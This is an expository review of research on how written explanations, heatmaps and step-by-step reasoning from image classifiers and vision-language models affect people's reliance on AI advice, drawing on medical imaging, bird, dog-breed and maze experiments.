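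The label used for comparison could matter just as much. If the app instead explains why it chose Baird's Sparrow over Savannah Sparrow, it will compare two species with streaked breasts. The user may learn exactly how the classifier distinguishes them but see nothing about the rust-coloured cap that would identify her bird.

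## Written reasoning and its effect on reliance

A written explanation can mention any feature, including the rust-coloured cap that a comparison with Savannah Sparrow would leave out. It does not require a fixed list of concepts or an edited photograph, and most people can read it without instructions. But the model can also write about a feature that did not affect its label, or one that the bird does not have.

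### How a model writes its reasons

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text as input and produces more text. Its image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which its language model uses to write an answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the picture and all the text so far, then selects one token and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72.

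Because each token depends on the text before it, it matters whether the label or the reasoning comes first. If the label comes first, the model computes:

P(label | image), then P(reasons | image, label)

If the reasoning comes first, it computes:

P(reasons | image), then P(label | image, reasons)

When a model writes the label before the reasons, the reasons cannot have influenced the label. They can if the model writes them first, but it still has the image when it produces the label, so the label may also depend on something not included in the reasons.

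The chest X-ray system that Kayser and colleagues tested uses the label-first order. Its image encoder turns an X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid with 1,024 numbers per cell, and the system uses these numbers both to predict a finding and to write about it. The researchers trained the text generator on sentences from radiologists' reports that link a finding to the evidence for it. The generator therefore learned what radiologists write when they report pneumonia, which may have little to do with how the system detected it. If the system predicts pneumonia by mistake, the generator still receives "pneumonia" as input and produces a sentence to support it.

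A model asked to reason step by step may still give its answer before its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked GPT-4 to diagnose patients and "explain step-by-step". In the example they print, GPT-4 starts with the diagnosis, a cancer that has spread from the eye, and then lists the supporting findings. When they asked GPT-4 only for a diagnosis of the same patient, it discussed the scans first and named the cancer's likely source at the end.

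An explanation can also leave out the picture. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (2025) examined the answers of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to 150 medical exam questions. The model answered 95 correctly. Of those 95 responses, 92 captured the information in the question's text, but only 80 contained an interpretation of the image. A reader of the other 15 could not tell whether the model had used the image without mentioning it or worked out the answer from the text alone.

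### Why a label can look more certain after reasoning

Written reasoning can also distort the score that appears beside a label. Suppose a model receives the photograph of the Chipping Sparrow with a shadow on its breast. It writes "The breast is streaked" in 60% of attempts and "The breast is plain" in the other 40%. It then gives Baird's Sparrow a probability of 95% after the first sentence and 5% after the second. Its overall chance of answering "Baird's Sparrow" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. But a user who sees only one attempt, with the first sentence, sees a score of 95%. That score leaves out the model's uncertainty about the breast because the model calculates it after writing that the breast is streaked.

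In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They tested several open vision-language models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and measured how well different confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if discarding the lowest-confidence answers removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random.

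One task was to identify the breeds of pets in photographs. Reasoning reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2%, and the ratio for the answer's probability fell from 0.710 to 0.231. For a version of the model trained to reason, the ratio was 0.120. A user who has learned to recheck answers with low scores would therefore get a much less useful warning from a model that reasons.

To find the cause, Welch and colleagues selected about 3,900 cases from another set of questions about pictures, all with reasoning that already contained the model's final answer. They hid every mention of that answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, almost as high as the 0.498 without any reasoning. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised it only to 0.210. The reasoning therefore worsened the score mostly because the model had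 already written its answer there.

A common remedy is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. In the sparrow example, about six runs in ten would return "Baird's Sparrow", which would show that the answer is uncertain. This worked well on the tasks that required more reasoning, and Welch and colleagues recommend it. But on the pet breeds, reasoning reduced the ratio for this measure too, from 0.525 to 0.264. All seven confidence scores they tried on that task became less informative, so the remedy may be weakest for the kind of task an image classifier performs.

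### False statements that stay in the reasoning

A model that wrongly writes "The breast is streaked" could still correct itself, because the photograph remains part of its input. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested how often this happens. They inserted one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one example, the model correctly answered that a cap was black, but it answered "red" when its reasoning began with a sentence saying the cap was red.

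Lyu and colleagues tested ten open models on 3,000 items, including 1,000 questions about ordinary photographs. For each model, they counted only the items it answered correctly both with no sentence inserted into its reasoning and with a true one inserted. On the photographs, the models got 94% of these items right when their reasoning began with a neutral sentence. When it began with a false sentence, they got only 50% right, and in 46% of cases they gave the answer the false sentence implied. The models did no better on questions they had originally answered with near certainty, so difficulty in seeing the object does not explain the errors. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the photographs with written descriptions containing the same facts, the models got 86% right.

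The models differed widely. Gemma-4-26B recovered from the false sentence in 84% of cases and ERNIE-4.5-VL in 16%. All ten had 7 to 35 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), and leading commercial models may do better. The researchers planted the errors, so these figures do not measure how often models make such errors unprompted.

Beginning the false sentence with "Looking at the image" also made all ten models less likely to recover on the photographs. A person reading the reasoning might take those words as a sign that the model had checked the picture.

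Even when a model recovered, its reasoning was often a poor record of how it did so. In a sample of the responses, the reasoning in more than half of the recoveries contained no mention of the conflict between the false sentence and the evidence. Across all three types of item, which also included charts and mathematics problems, the conclusion of the reasoning was the false answer 2,914 times, but the final answer was still correct in 742 of these cases. In those 742 cases, a user who rejected the answer because of the error in the reasoning would have rejected a correct one.

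Lyu and colleagues tried two remedies that helped. Adding the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" improved recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 percentage points, but also led some models to reject true statements, especially about charts and mathematics. Training models on examples of successful correction worked better, raising one model's recovery across all three types of item from 61.1% to 88.4%.

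### Clinicians with written explanations and heatmaps

In 2024, Kayser and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice when a written explanation supports a wrong label. They recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mainly looking for people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

- the system's suggested finding only
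- the finding with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the finding with a written explanation
- the finding with both

For each X-ray, participants read some information about the patient, saw one suggested finding, and rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". They answered only once, after seeing the suggestion. The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays, so each person saw about six wrong suggestions per condition. Participants saw the conditions in random order. The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI system, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. The best-performing fifth of participants received double pay.

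Three experienced radiologists decided whether each suggestion was right and rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. The researchers chose 80 of the 160 rated cases so that explanations of every quality were well represented.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. In general, they also agreed with the system 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation.

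As a rough estimate from these figures, the text seems to have made people about seven percentage points more likely to accept wrong advice than the other explanations did, but only about two points more likely to accept correct advice. Because most of the advice was correct, the two effects nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating to sort the cases into the four combinations. The table shows an example of each from the study.

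| Combination | Advice | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | The system wrongly suggested atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The poor explanations helped clinicians notice the error. |
| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | The system wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs). The explanations led clinicians to agree. |
| Confusing | Right | Less correct | The system correctly suggested aspiration (inhaled food or fluid). Clinicians were less accurate than without an explanation. |
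| Convincing | Right | More correct | The system correctly suggested pneumonia. Clinicians were very accurate, especially with text. |

Text did the most harm when the advice was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively correct. People were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation. This is the only case in which the study reports significantly more agreement with wrong advice for text than for no explanation. Its broader result about wrong advice compares text with heatmaps and with text and heatmaps combined.

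This willingness to accept text helped participants when correct advice came with a poorer explanation. Those with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heatmaps alone and 5.7 points more accurate than those with both. Overall, the correctness of the explanation affected accuracy less with text alone than with heatmaps or both. Participants seem to have been less sensitive to whether a sentence was true than to whether a heatmap looked right.

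Participants' ratings of usefulness fit this interpretation. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, presumably because an odd heatmap had alerted them to the error. Their ratings of written explanations showed no such pattern.

### When text and heatmaps work together

When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, as it does in the revealing and convincing combinations, people did best with text and heatmaps together. They were right about 84% of the time with both, compared with 79% with heatmaps alone. Text alone brought no improvement, as people were right 76.5% of the time with it and 77% with no explanation. (The 84%, 79% and 77% are calculated from the 76.5% and the differences that Kayser and colleagues report.)

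The researchers suggest that people combined information from the two explanations. For example, a heatmap could show the reader where in the image to check a sentence. If the text describes a cloudy area in the left lung and the heatmap highlights the right lung, the reader has a reason for doubt that neither explanation would give alone.

When the quality of the explanation did not match the advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Whether a hospital would benefit from showing both therefore depends on how often good explanations accompany right advice and poor ones accompany wrong advice. The study cannot show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers selected cases to include explanations of every quality.

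Kayser and colleagues registered their plans in advance but made many comparisons, which increases the risk of chance findings. After they corrected for this, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of combined explanations that matched the advice remained.

### What clinicians preferred

After the experiment, participants ranked the four versions. Text alone had the best average rank, 1.85, followed by text with heatmaps at 2.05. The version with no explanation averaged 2.98, and heatmaps alone came last at 3.11. Participants also rated text highest on all five qualities in the survey, and while judging the X-rays they consistently rated it the most useful explanation.

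Participants thought that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate on average than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate, so their trust depended on how the system presented its advice. They also accepted the most wrong advice from the version they liked best.

Participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The extra time with text, about seven seconds, suggests that they read it, so overlooking the text probably does not explain why they caught so few errors with it.

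### Wrong reasons for the right bird

An incorrect explanation can also lead people to reject correct advice. Morrison and colleagues studied this with 136 people whose knowledge of birds varied. Participants first identified the species in each photograph unaided, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation and could change their answer. Some received written explanations and others similar photographs. Everyone saw both correct explanations and incorrect ones, such as a description of a Cerulean Warbler as having a grey head.

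This design separates incorrect explanations from incorrect labels. When people first choose the wrong species and the AI suggests the right one, they should switch whether the explanation is correct or not. If they switch less often when it is incorrect, the explanation has caused underreliance, which would appear as a lower RAIR. Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations and people's expertise both affected how much people relied on the AI and how accurate they were with its help.

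Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and propose a measure of this effect called Deception of Reliance. It compares people's reliance when they see incorrect explanations and when they see correct ones. They also found that people's cognitive styles affected their decisions with the different types of explanation. Some people process words more easily and others pictures, so the same false description may not affect every user equally.

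Expertise could help in two ways. An experienced birdwatcher may recognise the warbler and accept the label despite the grey head in the description. She may also know that a description is false without comparing it with the photograph. A beginner has only the photograph and the text. If they don't match, she may not know whether the model got the species wrong or only the description.

### Adding a narrative to a heatmap

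Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, tested written explanations on a task closer to identifying birds. Participants classified photographs of dogs by breed with an AI's help. Each person saw some predictions with a Grad-CAM heatmap alone and others with a heatmap and a narrative by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Both kinds of explanation appeared with correct and incorrect predictions.

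The narratives made people more confident, especially when the prediction was correct, but did not improve their overall accuracy. People were also more likely to accept incorrect predictions that came with a narrative.

In the dog experiment, adding text to the heatmap led people to accept more errors. This seems to conflict with the X-ray experiment, where people who saw text and heatmaps together rejected wrong advice about as well as those who saw heatmaps alone, doing better by only about one point.

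The kind of text may explain the difference. The X-ray system wrote in the style of radiology reports, which often express uncertainty and mention other possible diagnoses, whereas GPT-4o wrote a narrative about another model's prediction. The participants' knowledge may also matter. Clinicians can check whether a lung looks cloudy, but someone who does not know how two similar breeds differ cannot check a description of the difference. Neither experiment tested these possibilities directly, but the results suggest that a heatmap does not reliably protect people against persuasive text.

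### Radiologists who read a model's steps

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about written reasoning. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description of the patient and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. A control group worked alone. Each of the other three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

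Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group, 7.2 points higher than the group given a simple diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than the group given the ranked list. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors.

The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the ranked list, it counts only agreement with the top diagnosis. No case in the step-by-step group had a wrong diagnosis and a correct explanation.

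| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | – | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice far less often than those who saw the ranked list. But those who saw a simple diagnosis accepted it about as rarely, so there is little evidence that the reasoning itself helped them spot errors. Its clearest advantage over the simple diagnosis was that radiologists followed correct advice more often, even when the explanation was incorrect. As in the X-ray experiment, false statements in the text did little to discourage people from accepting a correct diagnosis.

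The advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a simple diagnosis and 65% when it gave a ranked list, counting only its top answer. The step-by-step format therefore gave one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases than the simple format. If radiologists followed that diagnosis 90% of the time and would otherwise all have got the case wrong, it could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two formats.

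Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two. But the advantage disappeared when they considered only cases in which GPT-4's answers were equally good or equally bad in every format, with the step-by-step group right 94.0% of the time and the ranked-list group 95.8%. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out cases in which the advice made a larger difference.

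GPT-4 also made only four errors with step-by-step reasoning, five with a simple diagnosis and seven with a ranked list. In three of those seven cases, the correct diagnosis was further down the list, but radiologists often chose the top one. The researchers suspect that a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from considering others. The result may therefore reflect the drawbacks of ranked lists more than the benefits of reasoning.

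Much of the relevant information was also given in writing. In the printed example, the patient description mentioned the mass in her eye and the growths in her liver, and GPT-4's steps largely repeated this. A radiologist could check such reasoning by rereading the description, whereas someone with only a photograph of a sparrow has to judge the image itself.

### Expertise and persuasive errors

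Song and colleagues published a study of chest imaging in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, the study found that good rationales from language models made readers more likely to accept correct advice, but could also lead them to rely too much on incorrect suggestions. Expertise and confidence both reduced acceptance of incorrect suggestions, and expertise had the stronger effect.

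The same study found that the model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when it had descriptions written by experts. This resembles the gap between photographs and written descriptions that Lyu and colleagues found. A model may reason well about a correct description but be unable to produce that description from the image, in which case its written reasoning can be logical but wrong.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the whole field, cites a neuroradiology study as further evidence that fluent rationales encourage people to follow wrong advice. The critique attributes the rationales to GPT-4, but the title of the cited study (Talebi and colleagues, 2023) names GPT-3.5. According to the critique, the model sometimes recommended unusual scanning protocols for nonsensical reasons and rarely expressed uncertainty. This is weak evidence about reliance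 on image classifiers because the study concerned which protocol to use for a patient, not what an image showed, and the critique gives no figures for how often people followed the wrong recommendations.

People may recognise flawed reasoning more easily when they can compare it with better reasoning. In the study of medical exam questions, health professionals compared GPT-4V's explanations with those written by experts. When GPT-4V had answered correctly, 19 votes favoured the expert, 15 favoured GPT-4V and 61 were ties. When it had answered incorrectly, 47 favoured the expert, none favoured GPT-4V and eight were ties. However, the experts' explanations also supported the right answer, so the professionals may have preferred them for that reason. Someone using a bird app sees only the model's explanation and has no expert explanation to compare it with.

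## Why people check some explanations and accept others

A user who has only the app's explanation can compare it with her photograph, or she can take it as a sign that the app is good at identifying birds. Researchers have proposed three accounts of which she will do and whether it will help her. According to the competence-signal account, people defer to an AI simply because it offers an explanation. According to the cost-of-checking account, they weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. According to the verifiability account, an explanation helps only if it lets them tell whether the AI's answer is right.

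### Explanations as a sign of competence

If people treat an explanation as evidence of competence, they will accept more advice, both right and wrong, and the explanation's content will hardly matter. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, cites several studies in which merely providing explanations raised trust, in one case regardless of their quality. Afroogh and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

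*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also fits this account. In its experiment with tables of census and student data, participants followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when the predictions came with a neutrally worded explanation than when they came alone. But reliance seemed to taper off when the explanations were extremely persuasive, possibly because people found them unconvincing. The greater overall reliance does not show that people became worse at spotting wrong predictions.

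For image classifiers, the best evidence against the idea that merely showing an explanation makes people more willing to accept labels comes from a 2021 experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen. Every explanation they tested had this effect except the heatmap made without using the classifier.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) argues that overreliance is a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People can accept the AI's answer without effort, so they solve the problem themselves or check the answer only when the effort seems worthwhile.

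Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time, a right answer earns 10 cents, and checking catches every error and lets the user correct it. A user who accepts all the advice earns 8 cents per question on average, and one who always checks earns 10. If she would give up 3 cents to avoid the effort of checking, she does better to accept the advice, because checking earns her only 2 cents more. If an explanation makes checking easier, so that she would give up only 1 cent to avoid it, she comes out 1 cent ahead by checking.

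Real checks miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Allowing for both, the calculation for a task with two possible answers is:

Net value of checking = (1 − p)dv − pfv − c

Here p is the share of advice that is right, v is the value of a right answer, d is the share of errors that checking catches, f is the share of correct advice that checking leads her to reject, and c is the cost of checking. In the example above, this gives 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 cent. If the explanation is just as quick to read but reveals only 60% of the errors and makes 10% of the correct advice look wrong, the result is 1.2 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.6 cents, so checking is not worthwhile even though it is quick.

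Checking also becomes less valuable as the AI improves. If the advice were right 95% of the time, even a perfect check would be worth only half a cent, so a user might reasonably stop checking and accept the remaining errors.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

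In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of different sizes, and half saw the highlighted line as well as the suggestion. The table gives estimates of how much the line reduced overreliance. The estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the line cut a typical person's odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze by a factor of nearly six.

| Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
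|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Only the result for hard mazes was clear. This fits the theory, because following a line saves more effort in a large maze than in a small one. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit for medium mazes and did not find one. The interval for easy mazes is so wide that it includes the effect they found for hard mazes, so the easy-maze result is weak evidence that the line made no difference there.

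In the second experiment, they replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, left, up", for another 170 people. Overreliance was higher with the directions than with the line in both medium and hard mazes. It was no different from overreliance with the suggestion alone, which the competence-signal account does not easily explain, because written directions are also an explanation and should have made people more trusting.

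The third experiment made errors in hard mazes even easier to see. For 16 people, the line stopped where it met a wall, and for 15 others, it turned blue after crossing one. The group with the blue line accepted no wrong suggestions. But this group was very small, each person in it saw only about three wrong suggestions, and the researchers compared them with participants from the earlier experiments.

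The other two experiments varied the reward for a right answer and measured how much people valued an explanation. In the first, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents each, and the larger bonus reduced overreliance. In the second, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer. The first offer was 50 credits. The next offer fell to 25 if the person accepted and rose to 75 if they refused. After five choices, the gap between 100 and the latest offer showed how much pay the person would give up for the explanation. People valued the line about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

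Explanations of maze solutions are unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall, and a line that crosses none proves that the exit is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that highlights on images give incomplete information about a model's behaviour, and they leave open whether their theory extends to image classification.

### When an explanation can settle the answer

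Fok and Weld think this difference between mazes and most other tasks explains much of the field's conflicting evidence. They compare a maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The AI finds the solution, and the person only has to check it. A list of important features does not let the person check the answer, because it describes how the model reached it.

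Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments and judged whether each explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They were looking for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. All five results with verifiable explanations showed it. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The 24 include results for the heatmaps and prototypes in HIVE and for the explanations that Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so it needs confirmation from experiments in which the explanations are classified in advance.

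An explanation can be partly verifiable. Fok and Weld suggest that a line covering 90% of the route through a maze might still save enough effort to help. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when given partial solutions than when given no explanation, though complete solutions worked better.

Even in a maze, checking the explanation may not settle whether the answer is right. A line that crosses a wall is a bad explanation, but the suggested exit may still be correct by another route. Somebody who rejects the explanation has to solve the maze herself and may reject a right answer. A wrong answer can also come with a plausible explanation, and Fok and Weld think this is common enough that explanations seldom make errors clear.

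On this account, an explanation can help with a single decision even if it is not faithful to the model. If the AI found the maze's exit by some obscure calculation and drew the line afterwards, the line would be just as good a proof that the route works.

### What a user can check in a bird photograph

When the app labels the Chipping Sparrow "Baird's Sparrow", a heatmap lets the user confirm at a glance that the colour falls on the bird. The colour often falls there whether the label is right or wrong, so this check catches few errors. It can still reveal a gross mistake, as in Fok and Weld's example of a lung cancer classifier whose heatmap highlights something outside the lung. This may be why heatmaps have been better at exposing biases, such as a network's reliance on snow, than at helping people judge individual labels.

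A person can compare each concept in a bird classifier's list with the photograph, but a longer list takes more work, and the person has to know which concepts distinguish one species from another. The effort of checking might explain why about a third of participants who could edit a bird classifier's concepts never did, although some may have agreed with the list.

A counterfactual image mostly lets her verify a fact about the classifier rather than the bird. It might save her some effort by showing her what to look up in a field guide. Under the account based on the effort of checking, that would count as help but not as verification.

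A paragraph explaining a bird classifier's label could contain everything a reader needs to check it, including how the bird differs from similar species. But if the paragraph lists only true features that both species share, checking them won't reveal that the label is wrong. Effort is therefore only part of the problem. The clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment apparently took the time to read the text explanations, but were still worse at rejecting wrong advice with them than with a heatmap. This result fits the verifiability account better than the idea that they skipped the explanation to save effort.

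Fok and Weld describe another maze problem that is more like bird identification. People need to see lines to all three exits to check which one has the shortest route. Fok and Weld have not tested this, but by the same logic an explanation of "Baird's Sparrow" should also include the evidence for Chipping Sparrow. Showing the alternatives is not enough if the evidence for each one is hard to judge. HIVE's participants saw heatmaps for four species side by side, but did little better than guessing when the classifier was wrong.

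### Controls for exploring an explanation

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tested whether interactive controls make explanations easier to check or add to the work. The 24 participants, who had varied knowledge of birds and machine learning, tried mock-ups of heatmaps, concept lists and prototypes, each in a fixed version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation. The second linked parts of the bird to their names when people hovered over the explanation. The third let people change features such as wing colour and see how the explanation and label changed.

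People preferred the hovering version to both the fixed one and the one with editable features, and said it made the parts of the image easier to identify. Half of them said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. Half also found the editable features overwhelming, especially people who knew little about birds or machine learning. The six features had two options each, giving 64 possible birds, and in 61 of 72 trials people changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying the next. But six people used the edits to correct a misunderstanding of the concept list. Panigrahi and colleagues measured opinions and understanding, so their results suggest which controls reduce effort, but not which reduce overreliance.

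In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept a bird classifier's label. The classifier was CHM-Corr, one of the two patch-matching classifiers from the 2022 experiment. The explanation was fixed for 560 decisions. For the other 840, people could also choose which patches the classifier used and see whether the label changed. They did this about twice per photograph.

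| Explanation | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 85.2% | 60.1% | 72.7% |
| Interactive | 86.8% | 59.4% | 73.6% |

The controls made no significant difference, but people became more suspicious when a label changed after they chose new patches, whether the label was right or wrong. They accepted 91% of correct labels that stayed the same, but only 75% of those that changed. They accepted 47% of wrong labels that stayed the same and 35% to 38% of those that changed.

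A change in the label was probably a useful warning that the original was wrong. These averages imply that roughly three-quarters of the correct labels stayed the same, compared with fewer than half of the wrong ones. But people may already have doubted many of the wrong labels after seeing the fixed explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the lack of benefit. In most photographs the bird was large and central, so the classifier could usually find it without help. For some photographs, no choice of patches led to the right label.

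### Making people answer first

A designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, rather than making checking easier. This is called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it by asking people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. It explained its suggestions by listing the ingredients it had recognised and giving each replacement's carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour.

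Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. In the three forcing conditions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well the 199 participants included in the analysis identified the ingredient.

| Help | Correct, all meals | Correct, AI wrong | Followed the AI, AI wrong |
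|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion and explanation with forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, and the three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also led people to reject some good suggestions. Judging by the averages, accuracy when the AI was right appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67%.

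Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as a way to make relying on the AI take more effort. A user who has already spent 30 seconds looking at the meal saves less effort by accepting the AI's answer.

Making people answer before they see an AI's advice does not always improve their accuracy. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags and confidence scores from the start, and eight saw them only after making their own diagnoses. Neither group saw explanations. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%.

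Answering first seems to have made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Once they had committed to an answer, they changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. Forcing people to form an opinion first may therefore lead them to rely too much on their own first impression instead of on the AI.

The difference between the groups came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the two groups reported almost the same share of the AI's flags, 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into those diagnoses anyway, which would fit the idea that whether people check an explanation depends on how much effort checking takes. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

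*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

### What expertise changes

On the verifiability account, the same explanation can be useful to one person and useless to another. In Fok and Weld's example of a prostate scan, a reader can check a highlighted area only if she knows where the prostate is and that dark tissue may indicate a tumour. Similarly, an experienced birdwatcher can use "streaked breast" to rule out Chipping Sparrow, while a beginner can only look for streaks. Expertise makes checking easier and also increases the share of errors that people can catch by checking.

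Knowing about machine learning seems to help people check bird labels much less than knowing about birds does. The graduate students who saw CHM-Corr's fixed explanation accepted about as many correct labels as the participants in the 2022 experiment, and rejected about seven percentage points more of the wrong ones. They may have been slightly better at catching errors, but the difference could also come from the photographs, since the two groups saw different selections.

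Expertise in the task does not remove the influence of advice either. The AI gave the veterinary radiologists a percentage for each finding and displayed a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. The triangle itself raised the chance of reporting a finding by an estimated 24 percentage points among those who saw the advice from the start, compared with 11 points among those who gave their own answer first. A finding that scores 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 59%, so the specialists were reacting partly to the symbol.

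### Telling people about a model's limits

People also bring expectations to an explanation, and developers can influence these beforehand. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which indicated how familiar the image was to the model.

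The five groups received different introductions. One saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and two saw one of each. One of these last two groups also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output. Participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy.

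Only the warning about limits had a consistent effect on these ratings. People who received it trusted the predictions about six points more on a 100-point scale than the group that saw no examples, and their estimates of accuracy were also about six points higher. The confident and unconfident examples made little difference. Perhaps people took the warning as a sign of honesty or competence, but the experiment did not test why trust rose.

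In all five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions people had seen, so higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated. These averages also do not show whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones, which users need to do to catch errors.

Ventura and colleagues found that the set of 15 cases a person saw mattered more than the introduction. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and for an average of 30.6% of the variation in the gap between trust and various measures of the model's performance. The larger figure should be interpreted with caution because several of those measures differed between the sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating.

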